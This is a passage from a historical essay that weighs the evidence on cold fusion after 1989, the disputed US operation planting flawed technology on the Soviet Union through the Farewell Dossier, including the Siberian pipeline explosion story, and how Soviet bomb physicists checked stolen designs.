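Other positive results remained. Stanford reported excess heat of 10 to 30 per cent, and a group in Minnesota found excess heat in two of three cells. *Production of tritium from D2O electrolysis at a palladium cathode* (Packham, Wolf and colleagues, 1989), from Texas A&M, reported tritium in eleven cells. But the panel noted that no experiment that detected tritium had also detected the other particles that deuterium fusion should release with it.

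The panel listed 16 groups that had seen excess heat or bursts of it in at least some cells, and 26 that had not. The split is more even than cold fusion's reputation would suggest, but counting groups is a poor way to judge the claim. Douglas Morrison of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, noticed in May that results varied by region. All the groups that reported from the Soviet Union or China had found something, while those in Western Europe had found nothing. Laboratories with negative results had probably kept quiet in places where positive results were more welcome.

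The panel's own visits are better evidence. Its members never saw a cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time. When groups with positive results gave complete cells or materials to other laboratories, the effect usually did not reappear. The panel also could not find any difference in palladium, current or running time that separated the successes from the failures.

### The panel's verdict

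The Energy Secretary, James Watkins, had asked for the assessment in April. The panel had a draft by July and delivered its final report in November. It found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source or of a nuclear cause for the heat. It recommended against any special programme or research centre, but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for careful experiments through ordinary funding. Some sudden bursts of heat were too large to blame on calibration alone, and the panel said it did not understand them.

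The report would have been harsher without Norman Ramsey, the Nobel laureate who co-chaired the panel. He threatened to resign unless his colleagues added the preamble, in which the panel also admitted that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim. The department accepted the recommendations in March 1990. In its *Approval of Department's Response to the Energy Research Advisory Board's Report* (1990), officials said they would remain open to good proposals on a modest scale.

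### What it cost

Nobody has a full account of the spending, but some of the larger sums are public.

| Programme | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments across the United States | 1989 | several tens of millions of dollars (the panel's estimate) |
| National Cold Fusion Institute, Utah | August 1989 to June 1991 | about $4.5 million from the state |
| Fleischmann and Pons's laboratory in France, funded by Toyota | closed in 1998 | about £12 million |
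| Japan's New Hydrogen Energy programme | 1992 to 1997 | about $20 million |
| Google's re-examination | 2015 to 2019 | about $10 million |
| HERMES and CleanHME, funded by the European Union | 2020 to 2024 | about €9.7 million |
| ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research | from 2022 | about $10 million |

Without adjusting for inflation, this comes to somewhat more than $100 million over more than three decades. The true total is higher, because companies such as Clean Planet in Japan don't publish all they spend. Even so, it is small next to the international investment in ITER, a single conventional fusion reactor. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019), the report on Google's programme, puts that investment at $25 billion.

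Cold fusion could have cost much more. In April 1989 the University of Utah's president, Chase Peterson, suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million to a $100 million institute, according to Physics Today. A few weeks earlier, a congressional subcommittee had voted to move $5 million to cold fusion from magnetic fusion, the conventional approach, but the full committee refused. If Congress had shifted money in this way, the false result might have delayed research that had a better chance of working. There is little sign that cold fusion further delayed conventional fusion.

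Budgets don't record all of the time and laboratory use that went into testing cold fusion. The Caltech effort occupied a nuclear astrophysics laboratory for months and involved about 20 people at its peak. Stephen Kellogg, who had helped build its neutron detector, was trying to finish his own experiment at the same time.

### Why most stopped and a few did not

Caltech publicly rejected cold fusion at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, less than six weeks after its first cell. Its formal paper appeared in *Nature* in August. Most other laboratories gave up within months, but a few researchers are still working on cold fusion 37 years later.

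Stopping was easy for most of them. Lewis's researchers had begun with some palladium wire and a $60 bottle of heavy water, had staked nothing on the claim, and had other work to return to. The University of Utah stood to lose its reputation, its patents and a state-funded institute if the claim was false. The institute still closed within two years, after the state's money ran out and no larger sponsor appeared. The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion* reported that an outside review of the university's experiments had found excess heat but no proof of fusion.

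Researchers who continued had usually seen something themselves, such as an unexplained burst of heat. That was hard to dismiss, and because the result came and went, they had a reason to try again. The potential reward was also large enough that a country like Japan, which imports most of its fuel, could rationally spend $20 million on a small chance of unlimited energy. Japan gave up after five years, when its programme could not reproduce what Fleischmann and Pons had first claimed.

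Ridicule drove most people out of cold fusion quickly, but it made those who stayed harder to correct, and their isolation probably also kept the field going. Goodstein wrote in 1994 that mainstream scientists no longer read cold fusion papers and that cold fusion researchers, who felt under siege, rarely criticised each other. Bad experiments therefore survived alongside better ones, which gave outsiders even less reason to pay attention.

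### The defenders' case

Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the "failed replications" of 1989 weren't replications at all, because the experimenters didn't have a proper description of the original experiment. They cite Hagelstein, who recalls that Fleischmann and Pons found excess heat in only 10 to 20 per cent of their cathodes, the electrodes that absorb deuterium, and says that MIT tested just one. At that rate, a laboratory that tested one cathode would miss a real effect at least 80 per cent of the time.

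That is a fair objection to MIT's result, but a weaker one against the laboratories' combined results. There was a 9 to 31 per cent chance that all 11 of Harwell's cells would fail through bad luck. Adding MIT's one cathode, Caltech's five, about ten in Berlin and at least 20 at EG&G Idaho brings the total to about 47, and the chance that all of them would fail is below one per cent. This assumes that the cells were similar enough to Utah's to have worked, which defenders deny.

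They have a specific reason for denying it. In the 1990s Michael McKubre's group at SRI International, a research institute in California, found excess heat only when it had loaded the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. The *Critical Review of Theoretical Models for Anomalous Effects (Cold Fusion)* cites a Japanese experiment in which the heat became prominent at around 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. Many laboratories in 1989 may not have reached that level. Curtis Berlinguette, who led the team behind the Google report, told Discover that such high loading is unstable and hard to maintain long enough for reliable measurements. The threshold is a better explanation than "unknown reasons" because it is testable. But it fits poorly with some of the early successes, in which excess heat appeared within hours, or at currents far lower than those in cells that failed.

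The nuclear evidence is no more consistent. According to the same review, the excess energy was roughly 100,000 times what the tritium could explain, and the tritium implied about 100 million times more energy than the neutrons did. Defenders put more weight on helium. *Two-level systems coupled to an oscillator*, a theoretical paper by proponents, cites evidence of about 24 MeV of heat for each atom of helium-4, which is the amount that fusing deuterium into helium would release. If independent laboratories could reproduce that match while excluding helium from the air, it would be the best evidence for cold fusion.

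In 2004, eighteen reviewers reassessed the field for the Department of Energy. A third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place, and nearly all thought funders should consider individual, well-designed proposals. This is far more respect than cold fusion gets in popular accounts. Yet in 2021 ARPA-E, which was sympathetic enough to fund the field the next year, said nobody had a widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. The lack of such an experiment after 32 years counts heavily against the original claim.

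Messinger and colleagues also argue that the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against cold fusion, rather than for it, because wrongly dismissing a source of clean energy would be such a great loss. This argument doesn't depend on cold fusion being real. It is a good reason to keep a few careful experiments going, as the panel more or less recommended, but not to do anything larger. Any inventor can promise unlimited energy, and a test that accepts every claim with a large enough promised benefit doesn't help anyone choose between them. Messinger and colleagues' complaint about ridicule is stronger, because scientists could have rejected the claim without making it risky for a colleague to check it again.

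### What the new experiments show

Google funded about 30 researchers, in secret at first, to re-examine cold fusion with modern equipment. Berlinguette and colleagues found no evidence of the effect. They also had trouble producing the conditions under which it supposedly occurs, so they argued that the dismissal in 1989 might have been premature. Messinger and colleagues complain that this programme also lacked the original protocols. That may be true, but if nobody can now recover the protocols, no negative result will ever satisfy anyone who raises this objection.

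Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia later built the Thunderbird Reactor, a small particle accelerator joined to an electrochemical cell. The accelerator fires deuterium ions into a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. On the other side of the target, the cell uses one volt to push in more deuterium, which would otherwise take 800 atmospheres of pressure, according to UBC Chemistry. In August 2025 the group reported in *Nature* that the extra deuterium raised the fusion rate by 15 per cent on average. The preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, gives an uncertainty of two percentage points.

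The result shows that electrochemistry can increase the rate of a fusion reaction that is already happening. The simplest explanation is that the incoming ions have more deuterium to hit. The result does not support Fleischmann and Pons's claim that electrochemistry can start fusion by itself, because the accelerator supplies the energy that brings the nuclei together. The experiment also did not produce useful power. Nature Asia reports that the reactor yields about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input.

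Messinger and colleagues cite a newer claim, a 2025 paper from the CleanHME project that reports signs of a previously unknown way for deuterium nuclei to react at very low energies. In August 2026, Berkeley Lab (2026) offered to license a method that uses alpha particles from a radioactive source to trigger fusion in deuterium-loaded metal at ordinary temperatures. According to the advertisement, the method produces protons and neutrons at the same energies as ordinary deuterium fusion. That makes the claim easy to check, but an advertisement is not evidence that the method works. Even if it does work, that won't show that the Utah cells produced heat from fusion.

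### A false claim that started real research

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled fusion. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born scientist, had built a laboratory for him on Huemul Island, in a Patagonian lake, and claimed to have measured temperatures high enough for fusion. A technician suspected that a tilted photographic plate had produced the result, but Richter refused to repeat the test. Perón's reviewers later found the claim worthless, and the government shut the project down in 1952. People still disagree about whether Richter was a fraud or had fooled himself.

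In the United States, the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer read the news from Argentina and doubted that Richter's method could work. He began to think about what would work and soon came up with the *stellarator*, a device that holds hot gas in place with magnetic fields. The government funded him, and his first machine was running at Princeton by 1953. His project grew into the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which had a budget of $116 million in 2021. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had already proposed a magnetic fusion device in 1950, and the news from Argentina is said to have sped up its official approval.

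By the mid-1960s Spitzer thought the stellarator leaked hot gas too fast ever to be practical, and Princeton later switched to the Soviet design, the tokamak. But he and his colleagues had worked out much of the theory of hot gases in magnetic fields, which they needed for either machine. Others were already working on fusion, so research would very likely have begun without Richter, and his false claim perhaps saved a year or two.

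The two false claims led to such different results mainly because followers took different things from them. Argentina published no method, and Spitzer took only the goal, which was physically possible. Utah supplied an incomplete method, and most laboratories tried to copy it. If the method didn't work, copying it correctly could teach them little. Google's researchers came closer to Spitzer's approach when they used cold fusion as a reason to study metals packed with hydrogen. By 2019 they had nine peer-reviewed papers from this work but had not achieved cold fusion.

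## The Farewell Dossier: flawed technology planted on purpose

Fleischmann and Pons misled other laboratories unintentionally. In 1982, according to the official who proposed the idea, the United States began deliberately misleading the Soviet Union by letting Soviet spies acquire products designed to fail. The operation grew out of the Farewell Dossier, a set of KGB papers that a Soviet officer had passed to French intelligence. The papers are almost certainly genuine, but it is much less clear what the flawed products did inside the Soviet Union, because nearly every account comes from people who took part in the operation or worked with those who did.

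### The Soviet shopping list

Soviet science was strong, but Soviet factories struggled to turn laboratory results into products, and the country was more than a decade behind in computers and microelectronics. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), an article for a CIA journal, describes how the leadership responded in 1970 by setting up Directorate T, a KGB unit for collecting Western science and technology. Its operating arm, Line X, ran officers and agents abroad.

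Line X mostly sought items on lists it received from the Military-Industrial Commission and the State Committee on Science and Technology. The commission made sure the armed forces got the resources they needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* cites CIA testimony to Congress that the commission also oversaw the twelve ministries that put Western technology into Soviet military production.

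One visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples, and about a third of a 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), an article in a journal for former American intelligence officers, reports that Line X often shipped a ton of documents from Tokyo to Moscow every two weeks, and that about half of its material came through East European services.

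Gus Weiss, an economist who later served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, had suspected something like this since the early 1970s. He led the study behind President Nixon's 1974 order banning exports of the most powerful computers to communist countries, which left the Soviet Union to build or steal them. But he had only anecdotes, and intelligence officials told him there was no evidence of a coordinated plan.

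The evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a 53-year-old engineer and KGB colonel who evaluated what Line X collected. He had served in Paris in the 1960s and had grown disillusioned with Soviet life. From the spring of 1981 he gave the French about 4,000 documents, at times by swapping shopping baskets with a French attaché's wife in a Moscow market. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him at a summit in Ottawa that July, and the material reached the CIA in August.

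Vetrov named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and gave more than 100 leads to people they had recruited. He also supplied Directorate T's summaries of its goals, achievements and unmet needs. Weiss, who read the material, writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. That estimate may be too high if it rests on the directorate's own reports, because organisations have an incentive to overstate their success to their funders.

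### Weiss's plan

In January 1982 Weiss proposed a plan to William Casey, the director of the CIA. Line X would keep getting what it asked for, but the Americans would supply "improved" versions that looked genuine on arrival and failed later. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic.

The CIA and the Pentagon ran the programme with the FBI. The CIA's project leader and his associates first compared the shopping list with other intelligence and with export licence applications. American companies then helped them make altered versions of products that Line X was still looking for. They put these products where Line X would find them, with the FBI responsible inside the United States and the CIA elsewhere. In an example Oleson takes from the historian Derek Leebaert, the president of Texas Instruments let the Americans modify one of his company's chip-testing machines and leave it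 for Soviet agents to intercept in Rotterdam. The modified machine would work normally for a few months, long enough for its users to trust it.

The deception depended on the delay before the technology failed. Weiss describes an earlier case without such a delay, in which the Commerce Department caught Line X buying an embargoed computer through a dummy company. Officials replaced the computer with sandbags and a note, so the Soviets knew they had lost it as soon as they opened the crate.

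### Why the list mattered more than the flaws

A competent engineer can make a chip that fails after three months, but getting a rival to install it is much harder. Vetrov's papers showed the Americans what Soviet ministries had requested but not yet received, so the Americans could choose products that the Soviets already wanted and would probably use.

The officers' names were just as useful, because a banned computer that would look like a trap coming from a stranger probably would not if it came from a contact who had delivered for years. Vetrov's job was to evaluate incoming material, so his papers may also have shown what Soviet evaluators looked for. The Soviet system discouraged anyone from rechecking a product once it had passed evaluation. According to Leebaert, factory managers took the blame for breakdowns, and the KGB answered complaints by insisting that its technology was the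 best in the West.

But the list was going out of date. At about the time Weiss met Casey, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in Moscow and went to prison. His reports stopped in February 1982, before the first deliveries, so the Americans lost the man best placed to tell them whether the deception was working. The Soviet authorities later discovered his spying and executed him, in 1983 according to Weiss and in 1985 according to *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, a blog post that attacks the American version of events.

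### What supports each claimed effect

Weiss reports briefly that altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He adds that the Pentagon spread misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft. He calls the programme a great success that the Soviets never detected, but he does not name a factory, date a failure or estimate a cost.

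The claim about misleading data has the best support. In March 1986, ten years before Weiss's article, *The Nation* in the Los Angeles Times summarised an *Aviation Week & Space Technology* report on a Pentagon and CIA deception programme. The programme covered 15 to 20 projects, including stealth aircraft and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a defence against missiles. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* reported that the Pentagon had falsified publicly available technical data for more than two years, which also deceived Congress. It also reported that four senators had asked for an inquiry.

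These reports make it likely that the programme existed, although *Aviation Week*'s sources were officials involved in it. They do not show that any Soviet engineer acted on the false data. William Safire, a columnist who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote in a 2004 column reprinted by the Taipei Times that flawed designs for stealth and space defence had sent Russian scientists "down paths that wasted time and money". That would be the kind of dead end a leader hopes to cause, but Safire gives no example.

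The evidence for the chips is weaker. Time listed high-speed microchips among the projects with falsified data, but that doesn't show that anyone planted defective chips. Safire says designers made the planted chips to pass Soviet quality tests and then fail in use, but he doesn't identify any equipment that failed. Oleson, citing a YouTube video, reports that the Soviet defence minister wondered whether the KGB had supplied bad technology for the troops in Afghanistan. This would be good evidence if it came from Soviet records.

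Weiss's reference to turbines is puzzling. In August 1982 the Soviet Union was preparing to build a huge gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), a secret assessment from that month, lists the West German, Italian and British companies due to supply its turbines. These companies had ordinary commercial contracts, which the US government was trying to stop, so Line X had no need to steal the turbines. Weiss may have meant a domestic pipeline, but Soviet factories made most of the turbines on those. The CIA had a low opinion of their reliability, and Soviet engineers would have had little reason to suspect sabotage if another one broke down.

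Only the participants' word supports the claims about the chemical plants and the tractor factory. Weiss himself describes Soviet plants as badly organised, with poor quality control. Such plants lose output even without sabotage, so a record of a breakdown would not confirm the claims unless someone could trace the breakdown to the planted plans.

### The Soviet space shuttle

Weiss also writes that the Soviet space shuttle "was a rejected NASA design". He appears to rely on a conversation with James Fletcher, a head of NASA. He does not say clearly whether the operation planted the design, but Oleson lists it among the items the Americans shipped from 1982 onwards.

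The operation could not have led the Soviet Union to build a shuttle, because that decision came first. According to The Space Review, a decree approved the development of the vehicle, later called Buran, on 17 February 1976, almost six years before Weiss went to see Casey. The decree did not fix the design, but it required a vehicle that could take 30 tons into orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the capacity of the American shuttle.

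False data could still have affected details that Soviet engineers settled after 1982. Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the KGB that the Americans might be feeding it shuttle data. If so, Weiss was wrong that nobody detected the programme, but this claim also comes from the YouTube video. Oleson mistakenly says that the Soviet shuttle never flew. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988 and landed safely, so no planted flaw stopped it from flying. The real American shuttle probably influenced Buran far more than any false drawing. Soviet leaders saw it as a military threat and set out to match it, much as they had earlier followed Britain and France into supersonic airliners.

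### The pipeline explosion

Weiss's list does not include the most famous effect. In March 2004 Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had joined the National Security Council staff in January 1982, published a memoir called *At the Abyss*. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported its main claim, that the CIA had blown up a Siberian gas pipeline with planted software. According to Reed, the software controlled the pumps, turbines and valves, and after a delay it reset them to produce more pressure than the pipeline's joints and welds could stand. He called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". He wrote that American air defence staff feared a missile launch or a small nuclear device until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

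Safire's column dated the explosion to June 1982 and put its force at three kilotons. In his version, the Soviets wanted computer controls for the new export pipeline, and the Americans refused to sell them. The KGB then sent an agent to steal the software from a Canadian company, but the Americans, forewarned by Vetrov's papers, had altered it first. In an interview that Oleson quotes, Reed said the Soviets checked the software and that it ran well for four or five months.

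Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion, software or Canadian company. He may have had to leave those details out because they were secret. But Reed learned the story later. He wrote that Weiss took another 20 years to explain why there had been nothing to worry about. Weiss died in November 2003, before Reed's book came out, so reporters could not ask him about it. Reed said the CIA had cleared his account for publication, but reviewers in that process check for secrets, not accuracy.

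Safire's version doesn't fit the dates, because the pipeline was not yet carrying gas when he says it exploded. In August 1982 the CIA expected the new export pipeline to carry its first gas in about late 1985. On 22 October the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) still said the Soviet Union "plans to construct" it, and RFE/RL writes that construction was only beginning that year. Safire's version also gets the software wrong. The CIA names the French company Thomson-CSF as the supplier of the central control computers, and Elhuyar, a Basque magazine, describes the finished system as more than 450 linked computers running six million lines of code.

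Reed's story could still be true of a different line, since the Soviet Union had 132,000 kilometres of pipeline by 1980. Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, thought he knew which explosion Reed meant. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he called the American account "rubbish" and described an accident near Tobolsk that April, on a line that supplied Chelyabinsk. Builders had laid the pipe through a marsh without weights or a bend to let it expand. On a warm day it lengthened and rose to the surface. That night it shrank in the cold and snapped, and the flames set fire to a second pipeline 12 metres away. He said nobody was hurt, workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day, and he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

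Pchelintsev, a KGB veteran, had a motive to deny that his service stole and installed sabotaged technology. His claim that the damage was repaired in one day also sounds optimistic. But he admitted to careless Soviet construction and to an accident that the authorities had kept quiet for 22 years, which makes his account more believable than a flat denial.

The accident he described happened too early to be the CIA's work if Reed was right that the software ran for four or five months before the explosion. Weiss had proposed the operation only in January 1982. Accounts also disagree about when the explosion happened, so they imply very different dates for installing the software. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) puts the explosion as late as Halloween.

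| Account | Date of explosion | Software running since |
|---|---|---|
| Pchelintsev | April 1982 | November or December 1981 |
| Safire | June 1982 | January or February 1982 |
| Unredacted | around 31 October 1982 | late May or June 1982 |

The April accident is too early. An explosion in June would have left a few weeks after Weiss's meeting with Casey for the Americans to find the Canadian company, alter its software and let the KGB steal it, and for Soviet engineers to install it. The Halloween date leaves enough time, but it contradicts Reed, who said the explosion happened in the summer. Unredacted also places the explosion on the new trans-Siberian pipeline, which the Congressional Research Service had still described as a plan nine days earlier.

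The blog post that attacks the American version quotes Russian pipeline engineers, who say that pipelines have relief valves that work independently of the control computers, and that gas in the open cannot explode with a force of three kilotons. The first objection is a good one if Soviet builders had fitted such valves and they worked. On the second, a broken pipeline does contain enough energy for a three-kiloton explosion. Three kilotons is about 12.6 trillion joules, roughly the heat from burning 350,000 cubic metres of natural gas. A pipe 1.42 metres wide at 75 atmospheres, the CIA's figures for the export line, holds that much gas in about three kilometres. But gas burns only where it has mixed with air, so most of it would burn as a long fire instead of exploding at once.

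Satellites could well have detected such a fire. Reed may have been right about the alarm in the White House but wrong about its cause, especially if he heard the explanation from a colleague two decades later.

Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict whom Oleson quotes, judged in 2012 that the evidence was too thin to prove the use of a logic bomb, code that lies hidden and does damage later. He found no press reports from 1982 that confirmed the explosion, although the press reported other Soviet pipeline accidents in those years. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage mention no such attack. It also cites experts who thought a logic bomb would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time.

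The CIA's August 1982 assessment also makes a crippling explosion unlikely. Its analysts wrote that existing pipelines had spare capacity and that Moscow would meet its commitments to Western Europe. They may not have known about the operation, because Casey kept it from most of the agency, but they would probably have noticed a serious loss of gas. The export pipeline had not yet earned anything, so Oleson's claim that the explosion cost the Soviet Union billions of dollars in hard currency cannot be right for that pipeline.

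The explosion probably did not happen as Reed described it, but people still repeat the story. Oleson tells it as fact in his main text and mentions the doubts only in his footnotes and a closing note. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a legal commentary on sabotaging China's AI data, presents it as an established precedent without mentioning the doubts.

### Could exposure have helped the Americans?

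Weiss believed that the plan "could not lose", because if a double agent told the KGB about it, the Soviets would suspect everything Line X had collected and probably reject it. Reed called this the "intended endgame", in which the Soviets would know that some of their stolen technology was bogus but not which pieces.

Distrust can hurt a follower that depends on stolen technology, but only up to a point. If the Soviets had rejected everything Line X brought them, they would have been in much the same position as if Line X had stopped work, except that they would also have had to replace what they had already installed. They could instead have kept stealing and tested more, which would have hurt them less.

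Suppose a follower steals ten designs, one of them flawed. Each good design saves it 12 months of work, and testing a design thoroughly takes two months. If the follower learns of the plot and tests all ten, it saves 108 months on the nine good designs and spends 20 on testing, for a net saving of 88 months. It would have saved 120 if nobody had planted the flaw. If the follower never learns of the plot and the flawed design delays it by 30 months, its net saving is only 78 months. Exposure helps the follower in this case because testing takes less time than the flaw would have wasted.

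Weiss's argument works better for things that are hard to test. A chip designed to fail after several months will pass a short test, and engineers may be unable to check a false claim about stealth without building an aircraft. A *Wired* article that Oleson quotes makes this version of the argument, predicting that the KGB's customers would have had to "test and retest" every unit, with delays and recriminations. But another KGB veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, told The Moscow Times that the KGB already checked its secret purchases thoroughly. If he was right, exposure would have added less work than Weiss expected.

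It is also unclear whether the Soviets ever became suspicious. Weiss says they never detected the programme. If so, it did not benefit from Soviet distrust. Reed says they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology, and Safire says their suspicions stopped or delayed the work of thousands of technicians and scientists. Disruption on that scale should have left traces in Soviet records or memoirs, but Safire cites none.

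Suspicion can also fall on the wrong people. In 1985, after information about the dossier surfaced in France, Mitterrand came to believe that Vetrov had been an American plant sent to test whether France would share what it learned. According to Weiss, Mitterrand fired the head of the French service that had run Vetrov.

### Planting or denial

Western governments eventually used Vetrov's list of names to break up the network. Weiss says they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Oleson counts 47 expulsions from France and another 150 from other countries over the following year, and says the KGB hurriedly withdrew 200 more officers. The expulsions closed the channels that the planting relied on. According to Safire, Weiss had at first advised against deporting the officers because the Americans could use them.

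The expulsions probably did more harm than the planted products. Weiss calls the expulsions a "mortal blow". In summing up Vetrov's achievements at the end of his article, he credits him with the collapse of Soviet collection and with NATO's efforts to protect its technology, but doesn't mention the planted products, although they were Weiss's own idea. He estimates that Line X had been getting most of what Soviet planners asked for, so losing it hurt every programme that had relied on it. Planting could spoil only the items that the Americans managed to alter, and they had perhaps two years to do it.

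The collapse was partial. Some officers of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, escaped exposure, and the East European services that had supplied half of Line X's material presumably kept some of their own sources. The expulsions also cannot explain all of the Soviet Union's later troubles. Weiss also points to its military spending and the fall in oil prices in 1986.

Computers give some idea of what denying technology could do without deception. In 1994 Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote that the Soviet Union had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer of its own. Line X had not obtained a design for one, and Nixon's export ban had closed the legal route.

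The Americans could both plant flawed technology and expel the Line X officers, but the planting had to come first because it relied on those officers to carry the flawed goods. While they remained in place, they could also keep stealing sound technology. Nobody has published an estimate of what that technology was worth, and without one it is impossible to say whether the planting harmed the Soviet Union more than expelling the officers in early 1982 would have.

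## How followers checked stolen designs, and how deceptions backfired

If Weiss was right that the KGB never noticed the planted products, Soviet intelligence had grown more trusting since the Second World War. In 1941 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, received reports that Britain and the United States were doing atomic research. The reports were true, but according to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria thought they were probably a ploy to lead the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end.

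### A follower that expected a trick

Beria was suspicious, and the reports reached him when a false one could have done great harm. Germany had invaded in June 1941, nobody had yet shown that an atomic bomb was possible, and trying to build one would take scientists and scarce metals away from the war. Cook writes that more material came from John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, and later from a source on the British project. The Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge early in 1943.

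Kurchatov had some recent experience with unreliable foreign documents. In August 1941 he joined a team of physicists in Sevastopol who were reducing the magnetic fields of Soviet warships so that the ships would not set off German mines. British naval officers had arrived a few days earlier with useful equipment and with instruction manuals in which the Soviet team found major errors. One Soviet participant later recalled that nobody knew whether the errors were deliberate. The physicists could identify them either way, because they had tested their own system on a battleship in 1938.

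The atomic reports were much harder to check. Kurchatov started with one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium and two lathes. In a memorandum of March 1943 he wrote that the British material might have been invented to disorient Soviet science, and he admitted that he lacked the equipment to test much of it. He read it closely and, with little more than his own judgement to go on, decided it was genuine. He doubted some of the conclusions, but attributed them to mistakes by British scientists rather than planted flaws.

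His laboratory gradually added measurements to that judgement. One group measured the nuclear constants used in the calculations. Others worked on several kinds of reactor and more than one way of separating uranium, so a single false report could not have stopped the project. For security, very few of the physicists were told that the stolen documents existed. This also made their work a better check, because they couldn't adjust their results towards answers they didn't know.

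A Russian intelligence official quoted in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB West Was Used to Build Bomb* said that Soviet scientists could not have understood or assessed the stolen information if they had not already been close to the answer. He had an interest in sharing the credit between spies and scientists, but the episode in Sevastopol supports his claim. A follower's best protection against a planted flaw is often knowing enough to do the work without stealing anything.

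It is hard to say how much the suspicion delayed the project. About a year passed between the first reports and the order to resume work, but the invasion would probably have used up most of that year anyway. The checking seems to have caused little delay, because the physicists could check stolen calculations while they waited for uranium. By the spring of 1944 Kurchatov was reporting that the theoretical work was done and that he needed uranium, and in September he wrote to Beria to plead for more support.

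Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two. The first Soviet atomic bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists had proposed a smaller and more powerful design in 1948, but the copy came first. It had the advantage that the original was known to work, although the drawings could still have contained a planted flaw.

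In November 1945 Beria also had the physicist Yakov Terletskii question Niels Bohr directly, at two meetings in Copenhagen, and Kurchatov evaluated the answers. Beria (1945) reported on the approach at the end of the month in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*. The article *Soviet Nuclear Espionage in the USA during World War II* credits the operation with obtaining the missing information for the bomb. Bohr's answer was wrong on the hydrogen bomb, at least. He said a much more powerful bomb would be either unreasonable or, he believed, "unreal".

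Bohr may have meant this, or he may have been putting his visitor off. Goncharov writes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the reply did not persuade the project's directors to dismiss the intelligence they had, but did strengthen their view that they should put everything into the atomic bomb for now. This focus did little harm, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off.

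### The classical Super

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme followed the Americans into a dead end, although nobody had planned it. From 1942 the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues worked on a hydrogen bomb design later known as the *classical Super*. They believed it would work, and so did Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked on the American atomic project and was spying for Moscow.

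German Goncharov's history, *Thermonuclear Milestones*, is the main source for the Soviet side. He writes that he joined the project in 1952 and relied mainly on original Soviet documents. His dates are therefore better evidence than his judgments of who did well.

In September 1947 Fuchs told his Soviet contact that Teller and Enrico Fermi had more or less proved that the Super would work. The following March he handed over documents with theoretical support for the claim that the reaction would start, but only an assumption that it would then spread through the rest of the fuel. A competent reader could see that the spread was unproven, but it took years of calculation to show that it was impossible and that Fuchs had passed on a false result.

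Soviet leaders treated the documents as evidence that the Americans might be close to a major advance. In June 1948 they ordered more work on the idea, though Goncharov notes that the stated aim was to test the existing data, not yet to build a bomb. A group under Yakov Zel'dovich had been studying the problem since 1946. The government set up another group, under Igor Tamm, to verify and refine Zel'dovich's calculations. Unlike Zel'dovich, Tamm's group could not read the stolen documents.

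Within a few months, one of Tamm's physicists, Andrei Sakharov, thought of a different bomb design while going through the calculations. His colleagues called it the Layer Cake. Teller had proposed something similar in 1946, but Goncharov concludes that Sakharov reached the idea independently. The officials had asked for a check, and they might not have got an alternative as well if Tamm's group had spent those months studying the American documents.

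Withholding stolen data from Tamm's group also hurt its work. In March 1949 Yuli Khariton, a leading physicist at the Soviet weapons laboratory, asked Beria to let Tamm see stolen data on one important reaction. Officials refused because this would show the documents to "extra" people, but agreed to send the numbers without naming their source. The numbers arrived on 27 April, twelve days after an American journal had published similar data. Until then Tamm's group had been using an assumed value tens of times too low.

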